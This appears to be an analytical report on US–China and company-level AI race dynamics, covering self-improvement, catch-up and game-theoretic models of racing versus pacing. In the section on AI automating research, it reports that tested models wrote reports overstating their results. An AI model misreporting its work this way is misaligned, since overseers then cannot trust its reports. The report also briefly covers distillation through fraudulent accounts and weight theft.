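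North Korea has 7 percent of the United States' population and a minuscule economy by comparison, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win the auction even if it is weaker, and extra economic growth from AI wouldn't change that.

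Fearon also objects that people arguing about superintelligence can answer every defence by imagining an AI that defeats it, until the AI is controlling enemy generals' minds. He calls this "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. Pimpale's argument is better because he names particular machines, whose costs a reader can check. Believers in a decisive advantage may reply that a superintelligence would by definition think of weapons that people can't. That may be true, but a rival with slightly weaker AI could also think of new defences.

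Military superiority also doesn't guarantee political control. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even "wonder weapons" would not remove several limits on a state's ability to turn military strength into the outcomes it wants. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to install or keep the governments it wanted. America's survival was never at stake in those wars, so they show what a powerful state will give up on in such cases rather than the most it could do.

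On balance, the stronger case is that a lead in AI would not give the United States or China an overwhelming advantage over the other in the next several years. The satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes would take years to build and launch, and the other side would see the launches. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally have no comparable protection, and a country that leads in AI could gain an overwhelming advantage over them much sooner.

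### How self-improvement could widen a lead

In recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion", AI does the research that produces more capable AI. This affects a lead in two ways, the first of which applies even if the lead, measured in time, doesn't grow.

If capability doubles every T months, a developer that is L months ahead has 2^(L/T) times its rival's capability.

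| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

A rival six months behind has to make up a factor of 1.4 when capability doubles yearly, but a factor of 8 when it doubles every two months. Eight times the capability isn't necessarily eight times as useful. If capability means effective computing power, each doubling tends to improve performance by a similar amount, so the faster pace widens the gap from half of one such improvement to three. The wider gap may or may not include an improvement that matters to a military or a customer.

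The lead in months can grow as well. Suppose the leader's AI doubles the speed of its research while a rival six months behind still works at the old pace. After half a year, the leader has done twelve months of work at the old pace and the rival six, so the lead has grown from six months to twelve. It stops growing when the rival reaches the same speed.

Arbel and Tokson doubt this would last. Technologies usually show diminishing returns, and they expect hardware and electricity to become the bottleneck, where China may have the advantage. They conclude that rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves, unless the returns were exponential. That exception matters because a rival that follows the same path six months later falls further behind in capability while the leader is still accelerating. Once the leader slows down, the rival closes most of the gap,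 even if it stays six months behind.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models a leader and a follower to find out when a temporary lead fades and when it grows. With plenty of hardware available, the core of the model amounts to two equations. Let x be the gap in technology and z the gap in how widely each side uses it:

rate of change of x = a·x + β·z

rate of change of z = ρ·x + c·z

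The number a is negative if imitation erodes the leader's advantage in technology and positive if better AI speeds up its own improvement. The number c is negative because rivals catch up in adoption too. The number β measures how much the leader learns from wide use, and ρ measures how strongly better technology increases adoption. Even if a is negative too, the gap grows whenever β·ρ is larger than a·c.

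In one of Sytsma's illustrations, a and c are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead fades because β·ρ is 0.005, which is less than a·c at 0.0625. In another, a and c are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9, so β·ρ is 0.81, which exceeds a·c at 0.04, and the lead compounds even without self-improvement. A company would be in that position if it learned much more from its users than its competitors could copy.

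Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn from very wide ranges. The two sides returned to parity in only about 20 percent of them. Of the runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, 96 percent included self-improving AI. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't forecasts. He drew the parameter *a* evenly from about −0.3 to 0.5, which meant that roughly five runs in eight assumed from the start that technology gaps reinforce themselves. In runs where the gap grew but didn't reach a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after twenty years.

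The length of the head start made little difference to the kind of outcome. Extending it from 3 months to 24 made extreme gaps more common, but the share of runs that returned to parity stayed between 20 and 24 percent. The outcome depended more on whether feedback was faster than imitation. Sytsma's highest value for a also depends on imitation, because he assumes that a quarter of the extra speed from automated research would remain as a gap after rivals had copied what they could. If rivals could copy all of it, faster research would not widen the gap.

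### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence that the feedback has begun is METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. AI has done much worse on tests of whether it can do the research by itself.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported one of these in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-invented one they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers.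 The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

This evidence is consistent with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up a research team without having good ideas. Suppose coding and running experiments take 60 percent of a team's time and AI makes them five times as fast. The project then takes 40 + 12 = 52 percent as long as before, so the team works about 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did this work instantly, the team would be only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still need as long to choose the questions and judge the answers. The feedback can become explosive only if AI takes over the choosing and judging too. The models in both tests could not do that, though stronger ones have come out since.

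In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the recent growth in capability had come from better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If algorithms matter this much, AI that improved them could speed up progress before anyone built another data centre. But algorithms are also easier to copy than data centres. Kaplan still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

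AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that breakaway dominance requires a breakthrough its owner can defend, and that there may be no such breakthrough. A self-improving system would qualify only if rivals could neither steal it nor soon build their own.

### How rivals catch up

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. But a rival that learns a published method still has to build its own model.

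A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives away the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek built versions of its R1 model on Llama, whose weights Meta had released. Meta then reportedly assembled teams of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

Rivals can also learn from a model whose weights are secret. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass as that of a frequent user.

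People who change jobs take what they know with them, including methods their former employer never wrote down. Spies can also steal a model's weights. AI models sit in networked data centres owned by private companies, which makes them easier targets than nuclear secrets in government vaults. A thief who gets the weights has the leader's current model, but also needs the training methods and computing power to produce the next one. Theft therefore removes a lead only for a while, unless the thief can repeat it.

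Seeing that an approach works can be enough for a rival to reproduce it. Until September 2024, the leading models answered without a separate period of reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released that month, reasoned at length before answering and did much better on hard problems. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained the model, but its competitors now knew that the approach worked and concentrated on it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach successfully.

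This is Arbel and Tokson's best example, though the release dates make the gap look smaller than it was. OpenAI must have had a working version of o1 before releasing it, and DeepSeek may already have been pursuing the idea. The episode also didn't end the American lead. In September 2026, nearly two years after o1, Epoch AI still put the lead at a matter of months.

If followers mostly copy the leader, we would expect a lead of months to last for years. Copying stops them from falling far behind, but it doesn't take them past the leader. A follower can still get ahead with a discovery of its own. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 study from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes warns that a surprise breakthrough could let China reach AGI first.

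Arbel and Tokson also reject the word "race", because it implies a finish line. The space race ended when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but in AI each advance leads to another, and a military lead is useful only until the rival catches up. They argue that the only way to win permanently would be to use the lead to disable the rival, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who talk of winning should admit that it would require this.

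Being ahead in AI can matter a great deal at certain moments, even though the contest doesn't end when a model is released. If war broke out over Taiwan while one side had much better AI for finding ships and breaking into networks, it would help the other side little that it would have had the same AI within a year.

### What would make a lead last

Some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on computer chips. Arbel and Tokson give both as examples. Both depend on enormous investment and on manufacturing skill that engineers acquire through practice, so a rival with the blueprints would still be years from a working product. AI models are easy to copy, but the chips they run on are not, which is why American policy has concentrated on restricting chip exports. Sytsma cites estimates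 of 2.5 to 6.5 years to get a chip factory running and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre.

A lead in models could therefore last if its holder turned it into a lead in hardware. In Sytsma's simulations, this was almost the only way to reach a hundredfold income gap without self-improving AI. The leader earned more, bought more hardware, used its AI more widely and earned more again. A leader with a hundred times its rival's income that spent a tenth of it on hardware would be spending ten times the rival's entire annual income. But the early stages are slow, and a developer with a six-month lead can't finish even the quickest of those data centres before its rival catches up. It has to stay ahead through several generations of models or pay for the hardware some other way.

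Secrecy could also preserve a lead. A developer that used its best model only for its own research would prevent competitors from distilling it and would not show them which approach had worked. It would also give up sales that help pay for the next model, and would need investors or a government to replace that revenue. Secrecy becomes more attractive as self-improvement becomes more effective, because the model's research may be worth more than customers would pay to use it. Outsiders would find a secret lead hard to measure, and rivals might greatly overestimate or underestimate it.

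The leader also needs a good use for its lead. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* (2024) asks what a country would do if it got AGI a year or two before China. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects, seek international approval for air strikes, share the technology, or simply enjoy faster growth until the rival systems arrived. Growth alone would not secure much. An economy that grew by 10 percent in one year instead of 3 would end the year about 7 percent larger, and its rival would then begin to grow faster too. Sabotage and air strikes might extend the lead, but at the risk of war with a nuclear power.

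## When racing is in a party's own interest

Even a very valuable lead may not be worth racing for, because haste can cause a catastrophe in which nobody wins. Whether racing is in a party's interest depends on how much speed improves its chance of winning, how much danger speed adds, and what the rival does. A hypothetical game between two developers shows how these factors interact.

Each of the two developers goes either slow or fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing, but a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both choose the same speed, each wins half the time. If only one goes fast, it wins 90 percent of the time. If both go slow, the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, so each can expect 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5. The table shows the expected payoffs if speed is mildly, severely or extremely dangerous.

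| Danger of speed | Risk if one is fast | Risk if both are fast | Both slow | Lone fast party | Its slow rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 15% | 30% | 47.5 each | 76.5 | 8.5 | 35 each |
| Severe | 50% | 70% | 47.5 each | 45 | 5 | 15 each |
| Extreme | 50% | 95% | 47.5 each | 45 | 5 | 2.5 each |

When the danger is mild, a party does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 76.5 instead of 47.5 against a slow rival, and 35 instead of 8.5 against a fast one. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go fast and get 35 each, though each would get 47.5 if both went slow.

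When the danger is severe, a developer does best by matching its rival's speed. If the rival is slow, going slow yields a payoff of 47.5 and going fast yields 45. If the rival is fast, going slow yields 5 and going fast yields 15. The outcome is stable whether both go slow or both go fast, because neither developer can gain by changing speed alone. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. When the danger is extreme, going slow is always best, because even speeding up to match a fast rival would cut a developer's payoff from 5 to 2.5.

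Slowing down is the better choice only when the danger is high. Against a slow rival, a developer does better by going fast unless the risk exceeds about 47 percent. Against a fast rival, speeding up raises its chance of winning from 10 to 50 percent, so it should hold back only if its own speed would remove more than four fifths of the remaining chance of survival. Fear of a rival that is already racing is therefore a strong motive to race, even for a developer that thinks the race is a terrible idea.

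In the mild case, a developer that speeds up alone also reduces its rival's expected payoff by 39, from 47.5 to 8.5. Part of this loss comes from the rival's worse odds of winning. The rest is the hazard externality, the added danger that one party's speed imposes on others. Its size depends on which part is counted first. The extra 10 percentage points of risk reduce the rival's expected payoff by 5 if its odds of winning are still even, but by only 1 once those odds have fallen to 10 percent, because the rival was already unlikely to win.

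### Is the real contest a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think an AI race is unavoidable usually assume that it is a prisoner's dilemma. A philosophy teacher disputes this in the 2026 post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, using a game in which two sides either build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes and each gets zero. Suppose that success is worth W to the winner, that doom costs each side D, and that whoever builds first causes doom with probability p. A side that builds while the other pauses can expect

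(1 − p)·W − p·D

This is positive only if p is below W/(W + D). The threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, neither side wants to build as long as the other pauses, so the game is a stag hunt.

The cost of losing to the rival doesn't appear in the threshold, because a rival that has paused won't win. An American official who fears a Chinese superintelligence therefore has a reason to build one only if China is building one or might secretly be doing so. This is a good answer to people who argue that an agreement can't work because losing would be so terrible.

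The threshold depends heavily on how the leader compares the two outcomes. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader might expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age, which would make W enormous. The game also leaves out developers that continue slowly and still reach the prize, as in the invented game above.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also models a race to superintelligence as a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing costs and benefits. It argues that racing would increase nuclear instability and make safety research less likely to succeed, and that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. The paper adds that fear of a rival gaining such an advantage is as much a reason to cooperate as to race, since cooperation would also prevent it. That is true only if the parties keep cooperating,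 and in a stag hunt mutual racing is stable too.

A stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) observes that any change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, while a stag hunt may need only trust. Repetition can also make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because a party that cheats in one round can expect retaliation in the next. AI companies release new models every few months, so they have many chances to retaliate. But a party that expects to win permanently has no reason to fear retaliation.

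### How much safety competing teams give up

Developers can also choose how careful to be, as well as how fast to go. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their model starts from what each party wants, whereas the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations describe how states respond to each other's armaments.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

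A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The team already wins one time in n, and in those cases the cut in safety adds ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

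s = μ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if μ is at least e·n. Teams are therefore less careful when they are more hostile or more numerous, and more careful when skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The values in the table come from their formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Disaster risk, nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
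|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leading team needs only enough speed to deter the runner-up from competing. If its lead is Δ, it can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions.

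Adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The assumption about enmity accounts for much of the danger. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Some politicians talk about a Chinese victory this way, but few would literally think it as bad as human extinction. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they can't watch each other and slow down together, as any agreement would require.

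### What changes when firms can watch and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether profit-seeking firms could adopt pacing, a deliberate slowdown that lets safety work keep up, without a government forcing them to. It models two firms that can change speed at any time.

Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety methods can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow the further above it the firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

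Before a disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's AI improves, where α is larger than β. Each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β if both race, and at g·(α − β) if both follow the safety threshold exactly.

λ is the rate at which disasters occur when both parties race, assumed here to be constant. When the danger rises over time, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount. The comparison has three possible outcomes.

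- If λ is below (1 − g)·(α − β), the extra growth from racing together is worth more than the danger. Firms that start level at the safety threshold can't sustain permanent pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)·(α − β) and (1 − g)·α, pacing and racing are both stable. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but it will race if it expects the other to race regardless.
- If λ is above (1 − g)·α, a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does, so universal racing is no longer stable.

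The two cutoffs differ because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth from its own AI while its rival's AI harms it as much as before. If both slow down, each still gives up growth but suffers less from the other's progress.

Suppose, for example, that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 40 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 20 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 10 and 20 percent a year. If the yearly rate of disaster were just under 10 percent, the firms would race even though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 63 percent. The firms in this model care only about their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also cared about harm to the public.

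Pacing requires a sacrifice from the leader, because in the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh construct, the follower races until it catches up. In one of their examples, a leader with a small head start paces until the follower draws level and then races again, while the follower never slows down. The leader's total payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start, and the reduction in danger is only temporary. The leader would slow down only if it expected the follower to pace after catching up.

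Restraint is easier to start before AI is far beyond the safety threshold. After that, waiting for safety to catch up means so much lost growth and continued danger that even firms following the pacing strategy keep racing.

Safety progress can encourage either pacing or racing. A faster-moving safety threshold favours pacing, since firms give up less growth by following it. But if safety work only makes AI less dangerous at a given distance above the threshold, it lowers λ and can make racing worthwhile again. When danger rises in proportion to that distance, mutual racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

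### Why hidden progress undermines restraint

Firms in this model can sustain pacing by threatening to race if the other does. The threat works less well when each firm sees only the AI models its rival has deployed. If a new AI model stays hidden for L years, a firm that breaks the arrangement can race for that long before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of L·(1 − g), which it keeps even if both firms race from then on.

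Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range, where both pacing and racing are stable, pacing survives only if the delay L is short enough. With the growth rates in the example above, a constant hazard and a 30 percent yearly discount on future profits, their formula gives the longest such delay.

| Disaster rate per year if firms race | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 11% | About 6 months |
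| 12% | About 13 months |
| 15% | About 3 years |

These figures depend on the example, but the pattern is useful. When racing is only slightly worse than pacing, a few months of secrecy can be enough to make cheating worthwhile. An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal models would shorten that period of secrecy. If the disaster rate is below the lower cutoff, however, openness can't sustain pacing, because firms would race even if they could see everything.

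Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information about a close rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, so they also use it to check whether a rival is holding back. Real developers make decisions repeatedly, which makes this model the better guide to whether an agreement could last. But it doesn't include a sudden fear of being overtaken, and a company that sees a rival catching up may still panic.

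### How much of the speed comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI developers. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe would destroy all three businesses.

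| Situation | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Developers choose separately, but arriving early wins no extra prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets everyone's research share | 69 months | 6% |

A developer decides whether to delay by asking how much danger another month would remove. Gan calls this reduction in cumulative hazard the value of a month. Under a common rule that maximizes the developers' joint payoff, they accept the delay if its value is at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount future income. A racing developer accepts it only if the value is at least

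N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of developers, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The N·r term includes the hazard externality. A developer that speeds up endangers three businesses but counts only the loss of its own, so it requires three times as much safety to justify a month's delay. The other term comes from the contest. With r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent. A racing developer therefore delays only if a month removes about 8.3 percent of the hazard, which is 33 times the requirement under a common rule.

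This result doesn't require a winner-take-all contest. At Gan's value of κ, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which cause Gan removes first, just as the order of counting mattered in the invented game. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

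These results use the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance is 25 percent instead, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality matters more than the contest in that case.

Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, then set κ, the strength of the contest, to the value that would make them do so. He did not estimate κ from market data. Impatience and the hazard externality couldn't explain that much research, so the contest had to account for the rest. If real developers go fast because they underestimate the danger, for example, this method would wrongly attribute their haste to competition.

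The method also fails for some plausible inputs. If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed share, because each month at a dangerous level adds so much exposure that going faster offsets part of the risk it creates. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and the hazard externality alone would push developers past the assumed share, leaving nothing to attribute to the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. He argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but anyone who thinks it is about 10 percent can't use his figures to judge how much the contest matters.

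The 69-month figure is also extreme. Under the common rule, developers spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the takeoff still ends because that power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay completion by no more than a year, the risk would be 47 percent. The direction of Gan's finding is more credible than the number of months.

The model is more useful for comparing kinds of restraint. If only one developer adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This drop is only about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that binds everyone. Even if all three developers promised to go slow, each would gain by breaking the promise. The White House accord of September 2026, which lets each company choose its own speed, does not slow the race in Gan's model.

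If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and everyone's progress would depend on the same pool of research. Gan finds that developers would then choose to slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. But real publication is delayed and partial, and Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings to speed up.

In Gan's main case, more competitors raise the risk of catastrophe, from 53 percent with two developers to 81 percent with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In its model, an industry has a fixed pool of resources to divide between speed and safety, and splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

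They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational if rivals would create the danger anyway, because a firm that stays out still faces most of the risk but gives up its chance of the prize.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

All these models assume that parties calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually play. The experiment paired participants recruited online as rival companies. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development and then saw the other's choice.

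Choosing Safe moved a company forward by 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it forward by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a rival that chose Safe, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against a rival that chose Unsafe, Unsafe earned 2 points and Safe earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end got 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied.

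Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race, but only if they won or tied. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose it half the time.

The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people, from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
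|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

People were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that they would be. Willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict people's choices either.

The rules help explain why the threat of a 90 percent risk had so little effect. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. The 10 percent group hardly faced a dilemma, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

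The rival's last move influenced players' choices most. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after it chose Safe. This fits the stag hunt, in which people take risks because they expect others to.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely distinguishable from chance, and it became indistinguishable when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

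The experiment also lacked a hazard externality, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. It shows that people copy a rival's risky behaviour even when only they would be harmed. An experiment with a £2 prize can't show how a company's board would behave with billions at stake. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), had leading language models play the same game and found that they chose more extreme strategies than people did.

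### Wooden horses and mistaken beliefs

Katja Grace, who runs the AI researcher surveys at AI Impacts, argues that people confuse racing with having a reason to race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagines rival cities racing to drag giant wooden horses through their own gates. Each horse might contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are hauling in horses doesn't show that a city should want the biggest one in its own square.

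Whether racing is in a party's own interest matters because developers use the race to justify imposing risks on other people and to dismiss attempts at coordination as hopeless. Both excuses depend on racing being the best selfish choice. If it isn't, the developers are making a mistake, and rivals who understood their own interests could be persuaded to stop. In her earlier essay for Time, Grace listed facts that would settle the question, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one party's safety work protects everyone, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

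Grace's argument refutes the claim that if parties are racing, they must have an incentive to race. It doesn't show that the danger is high enough to make racing a mistake, and she calls what is inside the horses an open question.

The main reply is that parties act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the true risk. In the invented game, suppose speed is severely dangerous, but only one developer knows this and the other thinks the danger is mild. The optimist goes fast because that looks better to it whatever its rival does. The realist would prefer both to go slow, but against a fast rival it gets 15 by going fast and only 5 by going slow. The optimist's mistake therefore leads both to race, and each gets 15 instead of the 47.5 it would get if both went slow.

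The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is too optimistic. If each of five developers has an independent 20 percent chance of badly underestimating the danger, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. Rendall and colleagues point out that even parties that try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. They also think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

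Company leaders' public statements suggest that ignorance isn't the whole explanation. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it isn't zero. In that post's model, a 10 percent risk is enough to make a mutual pause stable if doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Leaders who accept such a risk may therefore value winning very highly, or may expect that others won't pause.

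A party may also race because it trusts itself more than its rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) links differences in how much the parties invest in safety to what it calls the "Saviour's Trap". A developer that expects its own AI to be safer than a rival's has an extra reason to build it first. Suppose it puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent if it wins and 40 percent if its rival does. Racing then seems to reduce the risk. But if its entry makes both sides hurry, and the risk rises to 45 percent even when the more careful developer wins, the world would have been safer if that developer had stayed out.

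Better evidence about the danger could therefore end a race based on a mistake, but only if it convinces even the least worried of the leading developers. In a true prisoner's dilemma, such evidence would not be enough, because each party would still gain by going faster.

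## How developers compete, and what it does to safety

Frontier developers are clearly in a hurry, but so are many companies whose work endangers nobody. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is hurrying because of a rival, so they must judge by its conduct. Five kinds of conduct would suggest racing, though a company in ordinary competition might do any of them for other reasons.

| Conduct | Ordinary reason | What would point to racing |
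|---|---|---|
| Spending far ahead of revenue | The company expects demand to grow | It pays extra to get computing power before a rival does |
| Shorter gaps between releases | Each improvement takes less work | It brings a release forward to beat a rival |
| Less testing time | Software now runs the tests | It skips checks that its testers want |
| Looser safety rules | The old rules were badly designed | It names rivals as the reason |
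| Secrecy | It is protecting trade secrets | It hides dangerous capabilities or accidents |

### Spending ahead of revenue

Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported. That is about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. OpenAI's commitments were once even larger relative to its revenue. Sam Altman wrote in November 2025 that they came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which was roughly 70 times the company's annualised revenue at the time.

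Such commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Anthropic's total sales would cover the $895 billion in four years if revenue doubled every year, but in about seven years at 20 percent growth, with nothing left for salaries. A large bet on future demand isn't evidence of racing by itself, since railway companies and chip makers also spend long before they earn. But Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts. That suggests racing more strongly, because a company that pays extra for computing power now is in a hurry, though perhaps only because customers are waiting.

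Heavy spending can affect safety whatever the motive, because a developer with large fixed bills loses more from a delay. If Anthropic had to pay the $895 billion in equal installments over ten years, it would owe about $1.7 billion a week, whether or not it had a new model to sell.

### Faster releases and shorter tests

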